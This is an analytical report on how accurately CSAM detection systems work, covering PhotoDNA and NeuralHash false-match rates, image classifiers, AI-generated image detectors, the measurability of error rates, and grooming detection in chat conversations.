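Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is many orders of magnitude higher than one in 50 billion. Whether they are right depends on what is being counted.

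Their own false positive rate is the share of photographs in a set that collide with another photograph in the same set. At a distance of 150, this was 2 in 202,599, or 0.001%. The share rises with the size of the set because each photograph has more others to collide with, and they estimate that it would reach 0.5% in a set of 100 million. But a service compares its customers' pictures with a list of known images, not with one another.

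Counting pairs of photographs is a fairer starting point. Without the duplicates, the set contains 197,970 photographs, or about 19.6 billion pairs (197,970 × 197,969 / 2). One false match in that many pairs is close to the claimed rate. If the true rate were 1 in 50 billion per pair, a test of this size would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. At a distance of 175, the 32 false matches amount to 1 in 612 million pairs, about 80 times the claimed rate.

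The requirement of 2008, however, was about misclassifying an image. Every picture that a customer uploads gets one chance of a false match for each entry on the list, so for small rates:

false matches per photograph ≈ false matches per pair × number of hashes on the list

If the list contains 9 million perceptual hashes, somewhat fewer than the 12.1 million hashes of all kinds that NCMEC shares, the single false pair at a distance of 150 translates into one false match for every 2,200 face photographs. Even if PhotoDNA's false match rate were exactly 1 in 50 billion per pair, its rate per photograph with this list would be about 1 in 5,600. A rate of 1 in 50 billion per photograph would require a rate of 1 in 450 quadrillion per pair, which nobody could confirm by testing alone.

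A third rate applies to accounts. The last row of the table assumes that one match is enough to flag a customer.

| What the rate counts | Distance 150 | Distance 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of face photographs | 1 in 19.6 billion | 1 in 612 million |
| Face photographs, against a list of 300,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Face photographs, against a list of 9 million | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 68 |
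| Accounts with 1,000 face photographs, against a list of 9 million | 37% | almost all |

These rates are extrapolations, and the column for a distance of 150 is based on a single false match. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of false matches therefore runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the rate per photograph against the longer list could be anywhere from 1 in 390 to 1 in 86,000. The 32 false matches at a distance of 175 give a more precise estimate. Neither column accounts for possible differences between celebrity portraits and the pictures on a real service or list.

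### Why the field data look far better

At a rate of one false match per 2,200 items, Microsoft's traffic in 2024 would have produced about 4.4 million false matches. The company identified about 26,000 items in that traffic as CSAM. LinkedIn, where portraits are presumably common, told the European Commission that it had processed more than 46 million images from the EU in 2023 and 2024. The same rate would have produced about 21,000 false matches there, but LinkedIn identified three images as CSAM.

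These comparisons are only suggestive, because neither company published its raw matches and reviewers may have dismissed some before they were counted. Google does count dismissed matches, and its reviewers rejected only 18 of 1,576 matches in EU messages in 2023.

Apple's own test is a more direct check on the extrapolation. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reported comparing 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes of NCMEC's collection and finding three false matches. Applying the arithmetic above to the 12 NeuralHash collisions among unblurred faces gives one false match in about 180 face photographs. At that rate, Apple should have found about 55,000 false matches even if only a tenth of its photographs were portraits. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches, whereas the same rate would give about 2,800.

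Celebrity portraits are a very poor guide to how NeuralHash performs against a real list, and the same is probably true of PhotoDNA.

Apple ran this test itself, and Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of Apple's figures, objects that outsiders know nothing about the photographs Apple used. But the selection would have to be very unusual to hide a discrepancy this large.

The most likely reason for the gap is that CelebA's pictures resemble one another. Most show a face from the front with little else in the frame. A service compares holiday photos, screenshots and portraits with pictures of abuse, and a portrait is more likely to resemble another portrait than a picture of abuse. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower. They asked organisations with access to such material to help them find out, but had received no positive response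 when they submitted the paper.

Companies may also use stricter thresholds. Microsoft has not disclosed its threshold. A threshold just below 144 would have removed the only false pair at a distance of 150, but it would also have missed more duplicates.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel see support for their estimates in Meta's report that it reversed 0.12% of its actions after appeals in 2024. The resemblance is weak evidence, because Meta's figure is a share of the items it acted on, while their estimates are shares of all the pictures in a set.

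The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* argues that critics made the same predictions about PhotoDNA years ago and that the many false positives they feared never appeared. This is a good argument against a rate close to 1 in 2,200 for ordinary traffic, since reviewers would almost certainly have noticed millions of false matches. It is weaker for the pictures that matter most, innocent photographs of children that are composed like images on the list. Dalins and colleagues found that some hash bits lean toward one value among abuse images, which gives some reason to expect more false matches for these photographs. Neither Apple's two test sets nor CelebA isolates such pictures.

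### Apple's thirty matches

A company can protect its customers from stray false matches by waiting for several matches before it acts. Apple designed its 2021 system, which it later withdrew, to alert the company to an account only after about 30 of the account's photographs had matched the list.

Apple set the number of matches needed to flag an account so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It had measured three errors in 100 million, but assumed a worst case of one in a million per photograph. Apple describes this margin as two orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 33. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple then assumed a photo library larger than any customer's and calculated how many matches to require.

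Apple's review gives no formula, but the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare and independent events occur, allows a check. If a library is expected to contain λ false matches, the chance of 30 or more is:

P(30 or more) = e^(−λ) × (λ³⁰/30! + λ³¹/31! + λ³²/32! + …)

For a library of a million photographs and an error rate of one in a million, λ is 1. The first term is e⁻¹/30! and the later terms add about 3%, so the probability of at least 30 false matches is 1.4 × 10⁻³³. This is far below the target of one in a trillion, which a threshold of 15 matches would also have met. A threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photographs.

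The calculation assumes that every photograph carries the same small risk and that one false match makes another no more likely. Neither is quite true. Someone who mostly photographs people may have a higher error rate than someone who photographs landscapes, and pictures taken seconds apart have similar hashes. The result is very sensitive to both:

| Assumption, for a library of a million photographs | Chance of 30 or more false matches |
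|---|---|
| One error in a million, all independent | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
| This customer's error rate is 10 times higher | 1 in 4 million |
| This customer's error rate is 30 times higher | 52% |
| One error in a million, but errors come in groups of 10 | 1 in 6,500 |
| One error in a million, but errors come in groups of 30 | 1 in 30 |

Apple's test on pornography is somewhat reassuring about the second and third rows. It found no errors in 500,000 pictures, which supports an error rate below six in a million for such pictures. At six in a million, the chance for a library of a million pictures would be about 1 in 400 billion, which narrowly misses Apple's target but is still tiny. No comparable figure exists for family photographs of children.

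The last row is a deliberately extreme case in which, if one of 30 similar shots matches the list, all of them do. NeuralHash gave different hashes to most of the near-duplicates in CelebA, so a whole burst would seldom match at once. But the groups of ten show that even moderate clustering would eliminate the margin that the Poisson sum appears to provide. Few customers own a million photographs, and a smaller library lowers the risk in every row.

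According to Educated Guesswork, besides counting matches, Apple planned to run a second perceptual hash on the matching pictures, then have employees look at those that matched again. The second hash would have helped to the extent that it made different mistakes from the first.

The 30-match threshold would have missed some abuse, because an account with 29 matching images would have stayed below it, however serious those images were. NeuralHash also misses some altered copies, so the real cut-off would have been higher. If it recognised 80% of the copies in an account, the customer would need 37 or 38 of them, on average, to produce 30 matches.

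## Classifying images no one has catalogued

Classifiers can find new images of abuse, which hash matching cannot, but they make more errors. Companies accept these errors because a new image may show a child who is still being abused. The Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* reports that in a 2023 survey of the coalition's members, 57% used at least one classifier to detect uncatalogued CSAM and 89% used image matching.

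### From labelled images to a score

A developer starts with images that people have labelled as CSAM or as something else. An ordinary company may not lawfully collect CSAM, so the abusive examples have to come from organisations authorised to hold them. Thorn trains its classifiers on confirmed CSAM from NCMEC and other partners, according to its *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025). The innocent examples matter just as much, because if they were all landscapes, the program could separate the two groups by detecting skin and would then flag photos of swimming lessons.

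A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A perceptual hash records roughly where a picture is light and dark, but an embedding reflects what the picture shows. Photographs of two different dogs usually have unrelated hashes and similar embeddings. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the embedding, x, by a weight, w, adds a constant, b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

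score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

During training, a program adjusts the weights until most abusive examples score close to 1 and most others score close to 0. The company then chooses the threshold.

Discord, a chat service, built its classifier on a general-purpose model, which the European Commission identifies as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and text together so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) explains that the company's engineers first used the model to measure how alike two images were, then found that it also showed promise on new CSAM. Employees check what the model finds. Once they confirm an image, its hash goes into the shared database, and ordinary matching can then detect copies of it.

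An older approach combines two detectors, one for nudity or pornography and one for age, so that training requires no CSAM. Developers can train the first on legal adult material and the second on ordinary photographs. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (2024) cites several such attempts, including NuDetective, a forensic tool that detects nudity, and AttM-CNN, a network that covers pornography, age and child sexual abuse.

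An abusive image must pass both tests in the joint design, so if each detector recognises 90% of such images and their mistakes are independent, the pair finds only 81%. The design also looks for a naked child, so it can flag a bath-time photograph as well as a picture of abuse. Thorn sells a competing product, but its objection that adult pornography "differs drastically" from CSAM is sound.

Age estimation has its own data problem. Christian Rathgeb, a biometrics researcher at the German university h_da, reports that face recognition used to get worse the younger the person was, because databases held so few children's faces. That work concerned recognising individuals, but a shortage of young faces would also make age estimation less accurate.

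### What the developers publish

Developers of these tools publish very little about their accuracy, and none of the figures below comes with a description of the test images.

| Tool | Published accuracy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn's classifier (now in Safer Predict) | 99% precision in one source, 99.9% with 80% recall in another | Size and make-up of the test set; false positive rate |
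| Google's Content Safety API | None in its documentation | All of it |
| Discord's model | None; "promising results" | All of it |
| Yubo's detection | Moderators took no action on 20% of flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024 | Separate figures for images and grooming; recall |

The 99.9% figure comes from the European Commission's impact assessment for the proposed CSA Regulation, the permanent EU law still under negotiation. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, says in its guide *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online* that the assessment relied on "bench tests" that appear to be Thorn's own and that nobody has independently verified. The figure is very probably the source of the Commission's later "0.1% false positive rate".

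From precision and recall, one can calculate the false positive rate for any assumed mix of test images, then apply it to the 9.6 billion items Microsoft scanned in 2024, assuming 26,000 of them were abusive.

| Share of test images that were CSAM | Implied false positive rate | False flags on Microsoft's traffic | Precision there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 7.7 million | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1 in 11,200 | 854,000 | 2.4% |
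| 1% | 1 in 124,000 | 78,000 | 21% |

The number of false flags could therefore vary a hundredfold for the same published result. The European Parliament's assessment, which CRIN quotes, instead assumed that a classifier would wrongly flag 0.1% of messages. On a service carrying a billion messages a day, checking the false flags would take about 800 people, which the assessment described as unfeasible.

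More recent figures suggest that Thorn's customers run the classifier at a much stricter setting than that. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025 and that the classifiers flagged just over 3.84 million of them as possible new CSAM. Even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate would be about 1 in 108,000. A rate of 0.1% would have produced about 415 million false flags. This assumes that the classifiers ran on every file, which Thorn does not state. The rate could be as high as 0.1% only if they ran on less than 1% of the files.

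Thorn does not report how many of the 3.84 million flags reviewers confirmed, so the precision could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Google presents its classifier, the Content Safety API, as a way to prioritize files for human review rather than as a detector. According to Google's *Tools for partners*, the API accepts either a file or an embedding of it, and partners must make their own decision about each file. ROOST's *Google Content Safety API*, documentation for a review tool called Coop, lists five priority levels, from very low to very high, and allows companies to use them only to route images to reviewers, never to trigger automatic action. It also recommends images of about 640 by 480 pixels and warns against enlarging smaller ones because enlarging them adds noise.

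Google advises partners to run the API just before manual review, on files that users have reported or that a pornography filter has flagged. Such files are far more likely to be abusive than an average upload, which raises precision in the partner's review queue.

Academics opposed to the EU proposal have argued that new abuse material comes to light through user complaints rather than AI. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* replies that Google and its partners presumably use the API because it finds such images. This is a reasonable inference, and Google's *What is CSAM?* confirms that the company's classifiers find never-before-seen CSAM, which specialist reviewers then verify. Yubo's figures for 2023 also suggest that classifiers find new material. The European Commission lists 938 EU accounts suspended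 for sharing new CSAM and only two for known CSAM. None of these sources addresses how much new material classifiers miss.

### The prosecutors' classifiers

The most candid figures come from people who don't sell the software, such as the prosecutors' unit ZAC NRW, which has worked on classifiers for seized evidence since 2017. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence to make great strides in the fight against child pornography* (2021) describes a cloud-based system for sorting such images, produced in an early project with the unit. ZAC NRW's *Statement for the public hearing* (2023), submitted to the German parliament, reports that a later tool, AIRA, found more than 90% of the illegal material, with a false positive rate in the "mid to low single-digit" percent range. Wilde reports a slightly higher rate of 5% to 7% for the unit's research classifiers, possibly because the systems or thresholds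 differed. Neither source describes the test images or gives a sample size.

A classifier with such rates can help investigators search a seized device even when few of its files are abusive. Suppose a computer holds a million files, of which 10,000 are abusive. A classifier with 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate flags 9,000 abusive files and 59,400 innocent ones. Nearly nine in ten flags are wrong, but an investigator has 68,400 files to look through instead of a million. This reduction matters because analysing digital evidence sometimes takes several years, according to what ZAC NRW told the parliament.

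Missed images also do less damage here than one would expect from the recall figure. Brodowski (2024), in *AI for the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Materials in Germany*, considers them acceptable under German law when the classifier finds many others on the same device, and acceptable within limits even when the missed image is the only one. A classifier with 90% recall has a 10% chance of missing a suspect's only abusive image, but a 0.1% chance of missing all of them if the suspect has three and the errors are independent.

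The classifier's errors may not be independent. If it is bad at one kind of picture, such as very dark ones, and all three pictures are dark, it could easily miss them all. Brodowski calls this kind of systematic error the main problem.

One such error has turned up at ZAC NRW. Wilde reports that classifiers of this kind flag irrelevant material, "not only a baby in a nappy, but flowers", and attributes this to shortcut learning. Training rewards a classifier for predicting the labels and for nothing else. Any regularity that separates the two groups of training images will do, whether or not it has anything to do with abuse. If most of the abusive examples were soft-focus close-ups in pinkish tones and few of the innocent ones were, for instance, the program could score well on its test images by recognising soft pink close-ups, and a photograph of a rose would then score highly. (This is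 a guess at the mechanism. Wilde does not identify the feature responsible.)

Wilde argues that engineers will never remove such errors, because they follow from "the structure of the world and the laws of mathematics". That seems too strong for flowers, since a developer who finds them flagged can add thousands to the innocent examples and retrain. But this fixes only the shortcuts that someone has noticed, and a test set from the same source as the training images tends to hide the rest. Flowers are also the easiest false positive for a reviewer to dismiss, while pictures of children are much harder.

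### What the pixels cannot settle

A classifier whose only input is an image must give two identical images the same score. If the law or common sense treats them differently because of who took them or why, training cannot enable the classifier to do the same.

A parent photographs a rash on a child's genitals and sends the picture to a doctor. The picture is a close-up of what a classifier looks for, and the accompanying message explains its purpose. Google reported a father to the authorities over photographs of this kind. The company has since worked with Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health on guidelines to help human reviewers judge puberty and distinguish medical images from others. According to WeProtect's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*, the guidelines fill a gap in the manual review of flagged images. They may help when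 an image contains clinical signs, but a parent's snapshot may contain none.

**A family on the beach.** Pose, framing and surrounding activity usually distinguish a picture of a toddler playing naked in the sand from a sexual image. A classifier trained with plenty of beach pictures among its innocent examples should learn most of this distinction, but it will still make mistakes. EDRi's *fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), from a digital rights group that opposes the proposal, lists images of naked children on a beach among the false positives in NCMEC's reports. Context can also make an innocent-looking picture suspicious. ZAC NRW uses the term "preference material" for pictures that are legal in themselves but indicate a sexual interest in children, and worries that a reviewing body might discard them. A folder of beach pictures of strangers' children means something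 different from a family album, even though each picture might be innocent on its own.

Software can mistake a young-looking adult for a child because an image shows how physically developed a person looks, which is only loosely related to age. CRIN says the line between teenagers and young adults is particularly hard to draw. In a hypothetical example, an age estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the company treats anyone who appears to be under 18 as a child, the software will wrongly classify 25% of 20-year-olds as children and miss 25% of 16-year-olds. If the company lowers the cut-off to an apparent age of 15, the software will wrongly classify only 5% of 20-year-olds but miss 63% of 16-year-olds. Better software would make fewer of these errors, but some adults look 16, and only outside evidence, such as a performer's identity documents,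 can establish their age.

A classifier may correctly identify an image of a naked 16-year-old, but whether anyone committed a crime depends on who made the image and who received it. ZAC NRW warned the German parliament about this type of mistake, in which the software identifies the image correctly but the legal assessment is wrong. Its examples were children below the age of criminal responsibility who post pictures of themselves, and young people who exchange images consensually, which German law exempts in some circumstances. EDRi counts consensual "sexting" between teenagers as a false positive. But the same image could have come from a blackmail victim who needs urgent help, and a classifier tuned to ignore teenagers' selfies would miss that victim.

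### AI-generated images

An AI-generated picture of a child raises two separate detection problems. The service has to recognise that the image shows abuse, and investigators want to know whether a camera or a program made it.

Whether an image is AI-generated matters because a real child may be in danger, but the answer doesn't settle whether there is a victim. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes synthetic images of children whom nobody had previously abused, and new images of known survivors. In the United States, the law on CSAM depends on whether an image includes a real or identifiable person, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026). A classifier cannot determine that from an unfamiliar face, so someone would have to find the child or the original photograph.

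In its reports to NCMEC, Google now tags images that its classifiers label as wholly or partly AI-generated. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) reports that over 30 days Google tagged about 50,000 files, roughly 6% of those analysed, and that about 11% of 53,000 reports contained at least one tagged file. NCMEC welcomed the tags because they help analysts prioritise cases involving real children. Google presents them as context for investigators, not as a final determination, and has not published an error rate.

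The harms of the two kinds of error are reversed here. A false positive is a photograph of a real child wrongly tagged "AI-generated", which police may then give lower priority. Google's percentages imply that it analysed about 830,000 files. If the system wrongly tagged even 1% of the real photographs among them, it would mislabel nearly 8,000 files in a month.

Public tests on ordinary images suggest that such errors can be large and that they vary widely between image generators. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) compares several detectors on the same real photographs and on the output of several generators. The table gives the share of each group that four of the detectors classified correctly.

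| Detector | Real photographs | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 93.5% | 77.0% | 0.7% | 41.4% | 86.0% |
| CNNDet | 96.5% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| AIDE | 66.7% | 45.7% | 2.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| NPR | 5.6% | 98.4% | 15.5% | 100% | 5.2% |

NPR's perfect score on Stable Diffusion XL is worthless because it also called 94% of the real photographs fake. UniFD caught three-quarters of the images from one version of DALL·E and almost none from the next. *FACT* (2026) likewise found that four of the newer detectors each did best on a different group of generators. It proposes software that chooses which forensic tools to apply to each image.

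Watermarks avoid this problem for the images that have them. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked for SynthID, a hidden signal that some companies embed in the images their systems generate. It found the watermark in none of 200 real photographs and only 36 of 200 AI-generated images, most of which dated from before OpenAI had finished introducing it. Zero errors in 200 photographs supports only the claim that the false positive rate is below 1.5%. An offender who runs an open model at home also has no reason to add a watermark.

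None of these three tests used CSAM, so they are only a guide to how Google's system might behave. Older research offers little help. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), an Australian review, found 33 empirical studies published between January 2010 and March 2024, all on using AI to detect or investigate abuse and none on how offenders use it.

### Wilde's argument that nobody can measure the errors

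Wilde goes further than complaining about missing figures. In Wilde's view, nobody could supply them for new material, even in principle. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Measuring a detector's error rate requires a representative sample of what it will meet, with the correct labels.
2. New material is by definition material that nobody has identified, so nobody can assemble a representative labelled sample of it.
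3. Therefore nobody can establish the error rate of a classifier for new material before deployment.

If this is right, the proposed CSA Regulation sets a requirement that cannot be met. It requires detection technology to be "sufficiently reliable", with the same wording for known material, new material and grooming. A recital also calls for regular checks of both error rates on representative data.

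Wilde supports the second premise with the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 work on unseen species, which built on ideas of Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The naturalist can estimate from the sample how much is missing, but not what the missing species look like.

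The analogy only partly fits, because most new CSAM shows the same kinds of abuse as earlier images. A classifier only has to recognise the category, and developers can test whether it can do so on images it was not trained on.

A developer could test a classifier on uncatalogued images by freezing it on 1 January and waiting. By July, police seizures and victims' reports will have uncovered thousands of images that nobody had catalogued when training ended. If the frozen classifier flags 800 out of 1,000 such images, its recall on them is 80%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The developer would have to exclude images that were found because the classifier flagged them, since its recall on those is 100% by construction. This test meets much of the second premise, but material that police eventually find may differ from material that nobody ever finds, and the classifier may do worse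 on the latter.

Experts could also label a random sample of everything on a service, which would let them identify abusive material that nobody has found yet. But this would take a lot of labor. If one item in 370,000 is abusive, as Microsoft counted, analysts would have to view about 37 million items to find 100 abusive ones. At ten seconds each, that is a year's work for nearly 60 people, who would spend almost all of that time looking through other people's private pictures. Sampling more heavily among items that scored just below the threshold would reduce the work. But it would reveal little about abuse that the classifier had confidently scored as harmless, and those are the most harmful errors that shortcut learning causes.

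The most serious objection to Wilde is that false positives can be measured using innocent images, which are plentiful. A company could run a classifier silently over 100 million pictures, take no action, and have people check whatever it flagged. If they rejected 500 of 600 flags, the false positive rate would be about 1 in 200,000 and the precision 17%. This test would not require a labelled sample of undiscovered abuse. Thorn's customers must already have most of the information for this calculation, because they process the files and review the flags.

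Wilde could fairly object that a silent run over private messages is the mass scanning under dispute, so the intrusion would happen before the measurement meant to justify it. This objection is strong against a new legal obligation, but much weaker against services that already scan voluntarily. It doesn't apply to tests on pictures that volunteers have donated, though few people would donate the family photographs that matter most. Reviewers can also mislabel images, and in several of the hard cases above they would need more than the image to judge it.

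Wilde's strongest point is about change over time. All these tests measure performance on material from the period when it was collected. UniFD's fall from 77% to 0.7% between two versions of the same generator shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. A classifier's recall on this year's abuse photographs may hold up next year, because cameras and children's appearance change slowly, but there is no comparable reason to expect that for synthetic images.

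Wilde's conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. Before deployment, a developer can measure false positives reasonably well and estimate recall on abuse that later came to light, but can only guess at recall on abuse that nobody ever finds.

### A plan registered in advance

Wilde proposes separate legal rules for known and new material. For known material, companies would measure performance on unfiltered traffic and publish the results periodically. For new material, a company could be ordered to scan only if a validation design had been registered before deployment. The design would specify how the company will obtain ground truth, who will provide it, what baseline the company will compare the classifier with, and on what schedule. Wilde asks only for the design because the results do not yet exist, and adds that if nobody can solve the validation problem, "that is the answer".

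The requirement is in some tension with the main argument. If measurement were impossible in principle, no design could succeed, and the requirement would amount to a ban. It makes more sense under the weaker conclusion. A company could commit in advance to a frozen classifier, a date after which newly discovered images count, a random sample of a stated size and a rule for borderline cases. It could not then pick whichever test gave the best results, or report precision without the mix of images used to measure it.

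ZAC NRW would avoid the problem by leaving classifiers out of routine scanning. In its statement to the German parliament, it recommends hash matching on unencrypted services. It argues that suspects who have new material nearly always have known material too, and that well-staffed investigators can work from the known material to the new. This approach would spare innocent users most of the false flags described here, but it would miss an abuser who photographs a child and shares nothing that is already on a hash list.

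## Detecting grooming in conversations

Image matching and classification can work only once a picture exists. Software that analyses conversations could help earlier, before an offender has persuaded a child to send a picture or to meet. According to the European Commission, NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Part of the rise may be due to the US duty to report enticement, which was new in 2024.

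Grooming detection is also the least accurate of the three kinds of detection. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Complementary impact assessment* (2023) of the proposed CSA Regulation concluded that companies could not use it on a large scale without high error rates, and that it was not ready for languages other than English or for different cultural contexts.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge

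Few lines in a grooming conversation are abusive on their own. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat logs*, summarise the usual stages. The offender befriends the child, asks about hobbies, finds out whether adults are watching, builds an exclusive bond, introduces sex, and then tries to meet or to start sexual activity online. The order can vary. "Are your parents home?" could come from a school friend who wants to visit, but it is a warning sign if the person asking is 35, has never met the child and has just asked for secrecy.

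Detection software often can't establish users' real ages, because adults pose as children, and children pose as adults to get past age limits. Two 15-year-olds who flirt may write exactly what a 40-year-old posing as a 15-year-old would write, and a program that analyzes only the text can't distinguish these conversations. Offenders may also start a conversation on one service and continue it on another, so each company sees only part of the exchange.

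ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child protection groups, compares detection technology to a metal detector, which reacts to metal and ignores everything else underground. The comparison suits hash matching fairly well but not grooming detection, because most of the words offenders use also occur in innocent conversations.

### From messages to a flag

Project Artemis, which Microsoft released in January 2020, shows how a typical system works. Engineers from Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Snap and Twitter built the prototype in 2018 after two days of analysing thousands of conversations, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office launches anti child grooming tool*. Farid, the co-developer of PhotoDNA, led the work. Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes these steps:

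1. The program checks a past conversation against a list of rules. Each rule is a search pattern for variants of a phrase and gives 1 if the phrase occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the conversation becomes a string of ones and zeros.
2. It adds the apparent ages of the two people, any sexual content, and information from their accounts.
3. Algorithms use all this to estimate what is going on (a relationship, sexual talk, a request for pictures, a plan to meet), how old each person is, and whether anyone is trying to conceal something.
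4. The program combines these estimates into a risk score. Each company decides what score sends a conversation to a human moderator.

The European Commission once cited an accuracy of 88% for Microsoft's Artemis tool. CRIN reports that Microsoft advised against relying on the figure in EU policy because it described "a single English-language technique trained on a small data set". Microsoft has since taken down its announcement of the tool as out of date. On its current *Content detection* page, the company says only that it "may" use grooming detection, and not on every service.

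Thorn's newer classifier replaces the phrase rules with a language model. Thorn's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* (2023) explains that further classifiers label each message with categories such as age, personal information or an attempt to meet, and that the system also scores the whole conversation. In Thorn's sample, one user asks whether the other chats with any other girls of the same age, then asks where one of them lives and how old she is, and is told she is 11. No message is sexual, but the system gives the conversation a grooming risk of 90%.

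The question about the girl's age scores 98.5% for the "age" label. The same question from an aunt would presumably get a similar score, because the label identifies the topic and not the intention. The evidence of grooming comes from the combination of labels.

A company that acted on single messages would flag almost everyone. CRIN quotes experts who say error rates for text alone are hard to reduce far below 5% to 10%. If the false positive rate were 5% per message and errors were independent, an innocent conversation of 100 messages would have a 99% chance of at least one false flag.

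Account data can help when the wording of a conversation is ambiguous. Microsoft identifies high-risk users partly by whether they have been in direct contact with people it suspended for sharing abuse imagery. An adult who writes to 50 children they don't know in a week also looks different from an uncle who writes to one niece, although a new football coach might show much the same pattern as the first adult.

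### A test set written by decoys

Researchers can rarely obtain real conversations between offenders and children, because they are private and sharing them could further harm the victims. Most studies instead use a collection called PAN 2012, from a competition in which entrants had to find the offenders among the users and then the lines that identified them as offenders. The training set contains 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, according to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, a paper on one of the entries. Only 142 of the users are offenders, and they appear in 2,015 conversations.

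The chats with real offenders come from Perverted Justice, an American group whose adult decoys posed as minors to catch them and whose work led to more than 600 convictions. The other conversations include ordinary chats and sexual ones from Omegle, a site that connected strangers.

A decoy wants the offender to keep writing and to say something incriminating, whereas a child may change the subject, become frightened or stop replying. A classifier trained on both sides of the conversation can learn to recognise decoys, which is useless on a real service.

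The offenders' chats also come from a different website than the innocent ones, so a program can score well by recognising each site's conventions. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) notes that the organisers did not remove these cues and that this may have inflated the results. ZAC NRW's image classifiers flagged flowers because of the same kind of shortcut.

Hamm and McKeever add that the organisers labelled the Omegle chats by source, not content, so some may contain grooming that is labelled innocent. Correctly flagging one of these chats counts as a false positive. Many researchers also discard conversations in which either person wrote fewer than seven messages, because they contain too little evidence to judge. A real service would have to assess these short conversations, and any early warning would have to come from them.

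The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The F0.5 variant gives more weight to precision. An early method reached an F1 of 0.87 on PAN 2012, and Hamm and McKeever list much higher scores for later methods, including their own in the last row of the table.

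| Method | What it looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on word counts | Offenders | 96% | 86% | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine on word frequencies | Offenders | 98% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Several classifiers combined | Conversations | 99% | 96% | 0.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | Conversations | – | – | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Offenders | – | – | 0.99 |

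The table leaves out one method from their list, with an F1 of 0.99 and an F0.5 of 0.94. These scores can't both describe the same predictions. An F1 of 0.99 requires precision and recall of at least about 98%, and F0.5 always lies between precision and recall, so it would also have to be at least about 0.98.

A support vector machine that uses only word frequencies does almost as well as a language model. Given the problems with the data, this is more likely because the test is easy than because grooming is easy to recognise from vocabulary.

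### What 92% accuracy means

The European Commission's 2025 report states that machine learning can detect grooming with an accuracy of 92%. The figure comes from *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, a meta-analysis by Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025) in *Scientific Reports*. Its abstract mentions 33 studies, while the text says that the review included 40 and the statistical analyses 26. The 92% pools only five results from three articles, all for one method, a simple neural network called a multilayer perceptron. Two other methods scored higher in the same table, at 94% and 95%.

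Nearly all the studies used PAN 2012 or other Perverted Justice chats. Offenders appear in only 3% of the conversations in the PAN 2012 training set, so a program that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. An accuracy of 92% is therefore little evidence by itself that a program can detect grooming, although researchers often filter or rebalance the data, which changes this baseline.

Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues also report a pooled precision of 81% and recall of 78% for the perceptron. If all three figures came from the same test, about one conversation in five would have been grooming, and the false positive rate would have been about 4.5%. This is a rough estimate, because each average pools a different set of studies.

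The averages also hide large differences. The researchers attribute 99.97% of the variation in the perceptron's accuracy to real differences between studies rather than chance. Random forests, another common method, had 99% precision and 25% recall, so they were nearly always right when they flagged a conversation but missed three-quarters of the grooming.

F1 scores for support vector machines ranged from 0.98 in a study that used PAN 2012 to 0.47 in one that used chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children. The two studies differed in other ways, and the MovieStarPlanet study dates from 2015. Still, such a large drop on a service with real children is a good reason to distrust scores from decoy chats like those in PAN 2012.

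### Newer language models

Hamm and McKeever also used a language model to sort the conversations by the offender's tone. Their classifiers detected friendly grooming more easily than grooming in a negative tone, which more closely resembled ordinary chat. A system could therefore have a high average recall and still miss many of the offenders who pressure or threaten children.

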